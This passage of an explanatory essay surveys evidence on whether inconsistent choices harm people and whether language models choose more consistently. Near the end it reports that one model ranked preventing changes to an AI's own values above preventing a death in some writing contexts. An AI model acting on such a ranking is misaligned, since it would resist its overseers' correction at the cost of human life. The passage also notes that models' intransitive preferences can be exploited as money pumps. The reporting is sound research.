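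Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden replied in 2016 that economists who do this assume what they need to show. These economists imagine a rational agent inside the person, with coherent preferences that psychological quirks prevent her from acting on. Psychologists study how attention, memory and feeling lead to choices, and have found no separate mechanism that would produce consistent choices if these influences were removed. Even if the customer knew everything about the food and had perfect self-control, she might still fancy the cake more when she saw it first, so removing her errors would not reveal which dessert she really prefers.

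Kahneman read this paper before publication and disagreed with it in emails that Sugden later published. He thought people have preferences about the conditions in which they choose, and feel that some choices come closer to their "true self" than others. Someone who saves nothing may feel that her true self wants to save. He believed most people would say they express themselves better when they are calm and have time to think.

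People are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they have lost one they had already bought than if they have lost the same amount in cash. Kahneman noticed that people who were asked about the lost ticket first often changed their minds after the question about the cash and decided to buy another ticket. Those who were asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and they gave the same answer when asked about the lost ticket. Both groups seemed to think it was better to view the loss as a loss of cash.

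Kahneman had also noticed cases where this didn't happen. When people made conflicting choices between medical programmes because the outcomes were described first as lives saved and then as lives lost, they were "dumbfounded" and had no sense that either answer was the real one. He accepted that the true self has no preference in such cases. He therefore did not think true preferences were complete or always consistent, and described them as "only less unreasonable than some alternatives."

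Sugden thought this still assumed too much. Sunstein and Thaler can help the cafeteria customer only if she has a stable view about which arrangement of the counter brings out her true self, and that view might also depend on when and how someone asks her. Kahneman and Sugden agreed that this was largely an empirical question. Kahneman expected such stable views to be common, while Sugden doubted it and found the idea of a true self problematic.

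Kahneman's position is easier to defend than Plott's because it does not require people to have a complete ranking that they can discover. But he described his observations as informal. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment offers a more careful way to let people decide which of their own answers to correct. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that an adviser might help a client who wants to follow the independence axiom by giving her something she would not have chosen. This seems reasonable if she changes her choice after seeing the conflict, since the adviser can then rely on her later judgment without assuming there is a rational agent inside her. If she wants to keep both the rule and the choice, as people did in 37% of conflicts, an adviser who picks one for her is relying on his own opinion.

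An experiment could test whether such corrections reveal a preference that was already there. Researchers could take people who reverse their preferences between the two bets and randomly assign them to different ways of reconsidering. One group would trade in auctions briefly, another would trade for much longer, and a third would read arguments for one answer or the other. If the groups reached similar preferences and still held them a month later, the result would favour those who try to recover true preferences. If the answers depended on the method of reconsidering, or faded like the job ratings, the result would favour Infante and colleagues.

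The evidence so far on bets and auctions fits Infante and colleagues' view better, since the direction of the reversals depended on how long people had traded. Kahneman's informal observation about theatre tickets, if it is right, supports the other side, because people reached the same answer in either order. People may well have true preferences about some things and not others. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised their choices within a single session of about an hour, so nobody knows whether they would have made the same corrections a week later.

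## Whether inconsistency costs people anything

Even if the woman with the two bets has no true preference between them, a trader who knows her choice and her prices can take $2 from her. Gustafsson's argument against inconsistency requires only that such a loss be possible. Someone who advises people to be more consistent has to show more than that, because consistency takes effort. Arkes and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which inconsistency had actually left somebody worse off, and found very few.

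### The search for losses

They first found 107 articles that mentioned transitivity together with money pumps or Dutch books (sets of bets that lose money whatever happens). None described a person who kept losing money because of a preference cycle. They then went through 1,036 articles on preference reversals and procedure invariance. Only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost anything as a result.

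They found even less evidence that breaking other rules of consistency leaves people worse off. None of 200 publications on contraction consistency and related conditions showed any harm. Hundreds of experiments have tested description invariance, but the only hints of harm came from studies of negotiation, in some of which the results counted towards business students' grades. Negotiators who saw the issues described as gains usually reached more agreements, but those who saw them described as losses sometimes made larger combined profits, so it is unclear which group the wording harmed.

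In October 2011, one of the three researchers also wrote to a professional mailing list with about 1,000 members. He asked for examples of people who had become poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs by violating rules of this kind. Members named ten studies in reply, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that 2004 study, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson asked people to divide imaginary money among bets. People's bets broke the conjunction rule, which says that the chance of two things both happening is never greater than the chance of either one. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar error with real payoffs in 1983.

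Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, and others may have tested for them, found nothing and had trouble publishing the result. Nearly all of the 1,036 articles were about something else, so they aren't evidence either way. Looking for money pumps also set a demanding standard, because it meant finding people who lost repeatedly. A trader who takes $2 from a thousand customers once each makes as much as one who takes $2 from the same customer a thousand times.

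### Experiments that exploited people

In the four experiments that tested for costs, researchers used people's own prices and choices to trade with them at a profit. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien did this in 1985, Chu and Chu in 1990, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in 2003, and Cherry and Shogren in 2007. Arkes and colleagues report that reversals became much rarer in three of the experiments:

| Experiment | Reversals before trading | Reversals after trading |
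|---|---|---|
| Chu and Chu, at most two trades | 39 | 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 | 1, after three trades |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | 33% | About half as many after three rounds, below 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren | Not reported | Only 2 of 54 people still reversed after three rounds |

In the 1985 experiment, reversals were uncommon at first and did not become rarer, but the average loss from each one fell by 39%. This could happen if people moved their two prices closer together without changing which was higher. A woman who had priced the bets $2 apart would now price them about $1.22 apart. She would still be inconsistent, but a trader would make less money from her.

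Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid reversals, or at least to make fewer of them, when reversals are costly. The participants learned by losing money, so the experiments also show that reversals can hurt people, and that people mind the loss enough to change their answers. Practice alone reduces reversals less reliably, as the repeated markets without such costly trades showed.

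It is harder to say whether people came to regard their reversals as mistakes. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students may have changed their prices only to protect their money, while feeling the same about the bets. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the trader had gone for good and then asking about the bets again. Participants who thought they had made a mistake would stay consistent, while those who were only protecting their money would have no reason to.

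People also learn more easily in a laboratory, where the trades come quickly and involve the same few bets. Outside it, someone might overpay for something one month and sell it too cheaply in another without comparing the two prices.

An observer might not recognise a money pump there either. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) point out in *Inconsistency Pays?* that about 500,000 American men have a vasectomy each year, and that nearly 10% later decide to reverse it, at a cost of $5,000 to $15,000. Such a man pays twice to end up roughly where he started, as Mr. S. did. But he may have changed his mind about having children, and few people would call the second operation a mistake just because he had.

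### Higher earnings among inconsistent people

Berg, Eckel and Johnson also tested whether inconsistent people do worse, using the answers of 881 people in Canada. Forty questions asked people to choose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, and 32 were about risk. The researchers calculated the total value of each person's answers, which was not the amount the person was actually paid. They discounted later payments by 5% a year and valued each gamble at its average payoff.

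For the questions about waiting, the researchers checked whether participants followed a rule called time consistency. By their measure, someone who would wait a year from today for a given return should accept the same return for a year's wait that starts later. Of the 881 participants, 758 broke this rule at least once, for waits of a year or a month. Their answers were worth $213 more on average than those of participants who never broke it, a large gap given that the highest and lowest totals in the whole sample were only $1,159 apart.

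The gap seems to come from impatience rather than consistency. Suppose a woman takes $65 today instead of $130 in a year, but would take $130 in two years over $65 in one. She would be consistent if she refused to wait both times, but her answers would be worth about $56 less. Waiting both times would be just as consistent, and her answers would be worth more than they are now. Someone who always waits gets the highest possible total on these questions.

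When Berg and colleagues compared a one-month wait starting today with one starting a year later, 302 people gave consistent answers. Of these, 36% refused to wait at any return on offer, even 200% a year, and 23% agreed to wait at every return. Consistency was easy for both groups because they gave the same answer to every question.

In a second comparison, the 553 people whose answers violated expected utility theory had totals $112 higher than the rest. They also took more risk, and controlling for that reduced the difference to $56. For 422 of them, the answers to two questions were enough to show a violation. Both questions offered $60 for certain. The alternative was an even chance of $120 or nothing in one, and an even chance of $80 or $40 in the other. Gambling on one question and taking the certain $60 on the other violates the theory unless the person is indifferent to risk. But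 every option in both questions is worth $60 on average, so changing these answers could not have raised anyone's total.

Most of the violators' advantage, $93 of the $112, came from the questions about waiting, which involved no gambles. This suggests the violators were more patient, or differed from the others in some related way. Controls for age, income, debt and success at school did not remove the advantage, but they may not have captured patience.

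A higher total is also a doubtful measure of success. A woman who needs the $65 for this week's rent may be right to refuse $130 in a year, and someone who dislikes risk accepts lower average earnings in return for certainty. Berg and colleagues say their results do not prove that time-inconsistent people are better off in general. The results do show that a perfectly consistent person can choose badly by a standard many people care about.

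Berg and colleagues had 156 of the participants answer the questions again about six months later. They report that the median participant changed 57 or 58 of the 72 answers, and that people who changed about this many had the highest totals. The count is hard to believe, because nearly all the questions had two options, and someone who tossed a coin both times would change only about half of her answers. Until someone explains the count, this result is weak evidence that changing answers raises people's totals.

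Choices between payments may not be a good test of time consistency. A person can borrow against a later payment, or take the earlier one because she doubts the later one will arrive. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) found very little time inconsistency when people chose between dated payments. It found considerably more present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the present, when people scheduled tasks that took real effort.

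Some people seem to regard this kind of inconsistency as a threat to their plans. Berg and colleagues cite a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) of a savings account in the Philippines that restricted withdrawals without paying extra interest. Time-inconsistent customers were more likely than others to open one, which makes sense if they expected that they would otherwise spend money they now wanted to save.

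### Consistent economists with inaccurate beliefs

Inconsistent beliefs could also harm people if they tend to be false. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested whether inconsistent beliefs are less accurate. They asked men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association about prostate cancer and the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for it. Nearly all the men were economists, and 125 answered enough questions for the main comparison.

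The interviewer told each man that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have the disease. The man then estimated how likely the test was to detect a cancer, and how likely a man with a positive result was to have one. Given those rates, the second estimate should be half the first. Among 2,000 such men, for example, 100 would test positive and 50 would have cancer. If the test detects 70% of cancers, 35 of the 100 men who test positive have cancer, or 35%. Only 24 men gave estimates that fitted this ratio exactly.

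The researchers measured accuracy with two other questions, about an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. Published estimates are 17.7% and 2.8%. Inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The 24 perfectly consistent men were somewhat less accurate than the others, though this could be chance, and they included the two least accurate men in the sample.

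Berg and colleagues calculate that they had about a 97% chance of detecting a true correlation of one third. By the same method, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1 is only about 20%, so they could easily have missed a weak link.

The two measures also test different abilities. A man can work out that one estimate should be half the other without knowing how common the disease is, or remember the death rate but get the arithmetic wrong. Consistency might matter more when people must draw new conclusions from facts they already know. The study also found no sign that inconsistency affected who took the PSA test, but the men's decisions depended more on advice from doctors and relatives than on their own beliefs about cancer.

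### Consistency and household wealth

Choi and colleagues found that their Dutch participants who chose more consistently, as measured by the CCEI, tended to have more household wealth. They used the score of the person most involved in managing the household's money, and their measure of wealth included savings, property, investments and debts but not pensions. Their main analysis covered 517 households and controlled for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. A CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, or about €17,000 for a household with €93,000, the median among those with wealth data.

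Wealth is a demanding test because it reflects many decisions over many years, most of them unlike dividing points between two accounts. But wealth is hard to measure, and this estimate is imprecise. The main analysis left out households with negative wealth and those whose financial manager was under 35. When the researchers measured the link in euros rather than percentages, which let them include households in debt, it was still large but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

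Adding income from two previous years hardly changed the estimate among the 449 households with earlier records, so the link does not seem to arise just because people who earned more were also more consistent. Choi and colleagues report that the estimate also changed little when they controlled for risk tolerance and personality test results.

The study cannot show that inconsistency made anyone poorer. Wealthier people may have had more practice at dividing money between investments, which would make wealth a cause of consistency. General ability could also raise both wealth and consistency. Berg, Eckel and Johnson cite a 2006 study by Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro, who found that people with stronger cognitive skills had a modest tendency to show fewer inconsistencies of this sort. Controls for education remove only part of that difference.

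Choi and colleagues treat the consistency score as a sign of a broader ability to make decisions. They do not claim that inconsistent choices directly reduce people's savings. On that view, training someone to pass GARP might do as little for her finances as training her to answer one type of question in an intelligence test.

Research on decision competence, which tests people on a range of judgment and decision problems, has the same difficulty. Parker and Fischhoff reported in 2005 that people who did badly on these problems also took more harmful risks. They had not tied the harm to inconsistency in particular, so Arkes and his co-workers did not count the finding as evidence that inconsistency is harmful, though several of their colleagues may well do so.

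The Dutch and Canadian results are compatible, partly because the two studies tested different rules. GARP does not require anyone to maximise expected utility, so a person could violate independence in every question about risk and still have a perfect CCEI. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Canadian totals came from the same answers that the researchers checked for consistency, while the Dutch households built up their wealth outside the experiment.

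### Certain losses and untested ones

Inconsistency clearly harms people when it leads them to choose an option that is worse by any reasonable standard. In the Dutch experiment, putting more points in the more expensive account was such a choice. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the scores. The average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They also cite a 2009 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who found consumers choosing credit options that were strictly worse than others available to them. Bets that break the conjunction rule can cost people money for the same reason, since a bet that two events will both happen wins only if a bet on either one alone would also win.

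Preference reversals cost people money when someone trades to exploit them, at least until people adjust. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature and found no study showing the same for preference cycles or for choices that change with the options on offer. A shop that puts an overpriced product beside the one it wants to sell presumably expects to profit, but its customers lose only if they would otherwise have bought something that suited them better.

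To test preference cycles, researchers could find people who cycle among three gambles, give each person one gamble, and offer the other two in turn for a small fee. They would tell half the participants about the whole series of offers in advance. If Loomes and Sugden are right that people see through such schemes, the informed half should stop paying almost at once. The other half would show how much money a trader could take by concealing his plan.

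To find out whether consistency makes people richer, researchers would have to run an experiment that changes it. They could show a randomly chosen group of adults where their financial choices conflict and let them revise those choices, while a second group spent the same time on general advice about money. They would then follow both groups for several years and compare their savings, debts and progress towards goals set at the start. The study would have to be much larger than the Dutch one. Even if the whole Dutch correlation were causal, raising consistency by a third of a standard deviation would increase wealth by only about 6%, and the Dutch study's 517 households were barely enough to detect a link three times as large.

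## Whether AI systems choose more consistently than people

Researchers can ask a large language model, such as ChatGPT, hundreds of thousands of questions, while a person tires after a few dozen. Since 2023 they have tested these models against many of the rules of consistent choice, and the results depend on the rule. On simple budget tasks, one model came closer to satisfying GARP than people usually do. The largest models rarely show preference cycles among very different outcomes, but models often fail stricter tests of transitivity, and their answers change with the form of the question. For most of these rules, nobody knows whether people do better, because the researchers tested only models.

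In this research, "a model prefers A to B" means that the model picks A more often than B. This doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

### Budgets and preference cycles

In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, a series of budgets to divide between two goods, in tasks about risk, waiting, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that the model's average CCEI, the score from 0 to 1 for how closely choices satisfy GARP, was above 0.997 in all four areas. People had scored lower in comparable experiments. Choi and colleagues' Dutch participants averaged 0.881.

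Andrews cautions that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so a test with more of both might expose more violations. A model, like a person, can also get a perfect score by following a very simple habit, such as spending half of every budget on each good. The high score depends, too, on how the researcher sets up the conversation. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models complied with GARP substantially less when told to answer as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

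Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers to get the probability that the model would pick one outcome over the other.

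To measure transitivity, the researchers drew three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% if each preference were decided by a coin toss.

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and assumed that the model picks x over y with probability

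Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ uses the normal curve to turn the gap into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 92% of the time. The researchers found the values that best matched a model's answers and checked how well they predicted its preferences. The larger the model, the better the fit.

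A cycle rate below 1% may still leave many cycles. The 500 outcomes form more than 20 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles. Someone trying to run a money pump could search for them by asking the model questions, which would be much harder with a person. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that people can exploit language models' intransitive preferences in this way.

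Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will also usually differ greatly in value, which makes cycles unlikely. Tversky found cycles in people's choices by using gambles that were much more alike.

### Small improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made the outcomes more similar. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and changed one important feature of each in steps, producing a ladder of seven versions from worst to best. A ladder about personal freedom, for instance, might start with a country where criticising the government means prison and end with one where anyone can do so safely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people checked them. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to put the steps in order and kept the 100 of 146 ladders on which its answers matched the intended order closely enough.

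The researchers compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth, it should pick the fifth at least as often when the alternative is the same. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if its rate of picking the ladder's version never fell from one step to the next. Each model faced 3,000 of these tests at a time. Some models took them with reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering, some took them without, and six did both:

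| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

These failures do not seem to come from confusion about the ladders. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

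Consistency also did not simply grow with scale in these results. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size, since the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger ones without it. But GLM-4.5-Hybrid got worse when it reasoned. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

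A model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it picks the fourth step over some statement 95% of the time and the fifth step only 90% of the time. It fails, but its preferences are still transitive because it prefers both steps to the statement. One lost comparison out of 20 can be enough to fail, so the models can do much worse here than in the earlier study without contradicting it.

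A model can also pass by not responding to the steps at all, because its rate then stays flat and doesn't fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average rates hardly rose from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, and this may be partly for the same reason, since it also reduced the share of tests in which their rates showed a statistically clear trend.

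### Labels and irrelevant options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested several rules on the same kind of choice. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, answering immediately with a single letter. The portfolios were described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. A typical choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models were Gemma 2 and 4, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, Ministral 3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

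When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time. To test transitivity, the researchers checked whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Eleven models did so in at least 95.7% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%. Choosing between A and C at random would give 50%.

The models were less consistent when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of picking A over B to stay the same when a third option is added. This is stricter than contraction consistency, which concerns only which option the chooser picks. The score is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change, so unchanged odds score 1. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. If the odds changed by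 the same factor in every question, that factor would be about 1.17 for Llama and about 15 for Gemma.

Even a large shift in the odds may not change the choice. If a model favours A by 99 to 1 and the third portfolio cuts the odds by a factor of 15, the model still favours A by more than 6 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the third portfolio matters mainly when the first two are close.

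Many models also strongly favored one label. When options A and B were the same portfolio, a model with no such bias would pick each half the time, but Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several others picked the same letter nearly every time. This bias could decide a choice between two nearly equal portfolios. For the transitivity test, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged out the bias, so someone who asks a model only once may get less consistent advice than the transitivity scores suggest.

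### Two ways of asking for a price

Most preference reversals in people violate procedure invariance. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested a closely related rule with flights, apartments and hotels. They described a traveller's or tenant's preferences to a model and asked it for the most that person would pay for an item. They also showed it two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

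Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight, listed at $360, and up to $450 for another, listed at $380. By these estimates, the first flight is worth $40 more than its price and the second $70 more. When the model compares the two offers directly, it should therefore estimate that the second could cost $30 more before the traveller became indifferent between them. If it estimates instead that the second would have to be cheaper for the traveller to be indifferent, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

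Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and made 48 such comparisons for each model. They counted a disagreement only if it was too large to put down to chance, and a reversal only if the two methods clearly favoured different offers:

| Model | Amounts disagreed | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
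| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers also looked for the set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for both flights and hotels, so its low rate of disagreement may only reflect more scattered repeated answers, which make a disagreement harder to detect.

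These tests assume that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which may not be true of someone on a tight budget. They also measure how consistently a model estimates another person's preferences. A model could fail because it is bad at estimating what travellers want, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the model's.

### Several rankings in one model

All of these researchers compare a model's answers with what a single ranking would produce. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead draw on several rankings, each of them transitive. Voting theorists have long known that this can produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

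- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, labels and order, then looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

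In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for a single ranking with independent random noise to explain. They remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

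The researchers then estimated how many rankings each model used. A model that used two equally often would score 2, and one that nearly always used the same ranking would score close to 1. An asterisk marks estimates that the fitting procedure did not settle on reliably:

| Chooser | Runaway car | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
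| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. But this doesn't show that a model holds several sets of values, because it also took more than one ranking to explain several models' answers about the size of cities, which have only one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons at once could look like extra rankings. Their method became less accurate in trials with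 five rankings, so the scores near 5 are the least certain.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines "incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance (scatter between repeated attempts) rather than bias (a tendency to make the same mistake each time). This is different from all of these violations. A model that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A has a preference cycle but no variance. A model's answers can also vary because it sometimes slips while following a single ranking, even though its usual choices are transitive. Measuring error also requires a right answer, which exists for the size of Denver but not for a choice between two reasonable portfolios.

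### The task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between the same outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 50 outcomes came from Mazeika and colleagues' study and included saving lives, receiving money and giving AI systems more computing power.

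Each model ranked outcomes in nearly the same order across tasks. The correlation between its rankings in any two tasks averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied more. The highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest for the typical pair of outcomes, and nearly twice the lowest for money and human lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when writing news.

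In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as how democratic they were or how interesting their culture was. Giving Llama-3.3-70B a different task significantly changed its preferences in 37% of the comparisons between settings. Rewording the question did so in 10% of the researchers' checks, and changing the amount of randomness in its answers did so in 5%. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least.

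These shifts may not be inconsistent. Like Sen's dinner guest, a model may be following a norm that an observer has left out of the description of the choice. A school essay and a Reddit post have different readers, and the model may be choosing what suits each of them. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Either way, a utility function measured in one setting may predict the model's choices badly in another.

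*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, using 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks and three games in which individual and shared interests conflict. Preferences estimated from the standard tasks did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but preferences estimated from one game, together with the models' typical errors, helped predict play in the others. The models may have fairly stable tendencies that the standard tasks do not detect.

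### Comparing models with people

Only two of these results include human figures, and only the one for GPT-3.5 compares a model's consistency with that of individual people. The human score of 2.57 for the runaway car comes from a crowd's pooled answers. It shows that people disagree with one another, since one group of answers tended to protect children and pregnant women and another tended to protect doctors and executives. Each person could still have had a single transitive ranking.

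Older experiments can't fill the gap because they used choices designed to produce inconsistency. The students in Rotterdam showed preference cycles about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study. But Baillon and colleagues gave the students gambles meant to produce cycles, while Mazeika and colleagues drew outcomes at random. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's cycles, too, occur mainly among options of nearly equal value. Lichtenstein and Slovic also chose bets that they expected to cause reversals, so their rate of 42.5% can't be compared with the 2% to 13% in the audit of flights, apartments and hotels.

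Randomness complicates the comparison too. The Rotterdam students gave the same answer to a repeated question only 73% of the time. A researcher can make a model repeat itself almost perfectly by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects each word. Ajayi and colleagues set it to zero, while Buchanan and Foster set it to one. A model's advantage over people in repeating choices may therefore depend on this setting, which people do not have.

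People have the advantage of remembering their earlier answers. The students who priced a keyboard and a trackball could keep the two prices consistent because they gave one right after the other. In most tests on models, each question starts a new conversation, so the model has no access to its earlier answers. A fair test would either show the model its previous answers or question people weeks apart.

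Ford and colleagues propose asking people the same questions they asked the models, which would show whether the models are less consistent than the people whose judgments they replace. No one has done this yet, so the clearest evidence that a model is more consistent than people comes from tests of GPT-3.5 on splitting a budget between two goods. Researchers have tested the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on pricing, but have no human scores for comparison.

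## Whether more consistency means coherent agency

GPT-3.5 divided its budgets almost exactly as a utility maximiser would, but this does not show whether it was pursuing goals. Coherent agency means having goals that stay the same across contexts and guide what the agent does. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to develop it because inconsistent choices waste things the system values. Others think consistency implies nothing about goals, since some utility function fits any behaviour. A system might also be consistent only because it follows a fixed rule.

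### The pressure to stop wasting things

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that agents can be exploited unless they maximise expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has made similar arguments for years. He thinks powerful reasoning follows laws, such as maximising expected utility, that people can understand even when they cannot predict what a system will do.

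Suppose a company's purchasing system buys parts for $15 on Tuesdays and sells the spare ones for $13 on Wednesdays. The system might detect the loss and change its own behaviour. If it doesn't, its developers might retrain it, or the company might replace it with a rival product. None of these corrections requires knowing about transitivity. The more capable the system and the more trades it makes, the less likely such a loss is to last.

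Katja Grace defends a weaker claim in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She thinks there is a force towards coherence, possibly too weak to matter in many cases. To reform itself, a system must be able to detect its inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to justify the change and must motivate the system to become consistent. People meet some of these conditions, but Grace points out that they are still inconsistent about Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

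Grace also expects that systems under this pressure will usually keep roughly the goals they had and pursue them with less waste. A creature that is indifferent about whether to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. Conflicting goals waste effort, as when two drivers keep taking the wheel from each other to go to different places, and the car gets further if one of them gives way.

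If capability brings consistency, more capable models should show fewer preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found this when they asked models about hypothetical outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. When the models picked which of two questions to answer, the correlation between a model's score on a capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67.

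Some of this trend may come from weaker models picking an option because of its position. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for a second set of tasks, based on real jobs. The weaker correlation could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring consistency, but a model can become more consistent by no longer favouring the first option, without acquiring a goal.

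### The twitching robot

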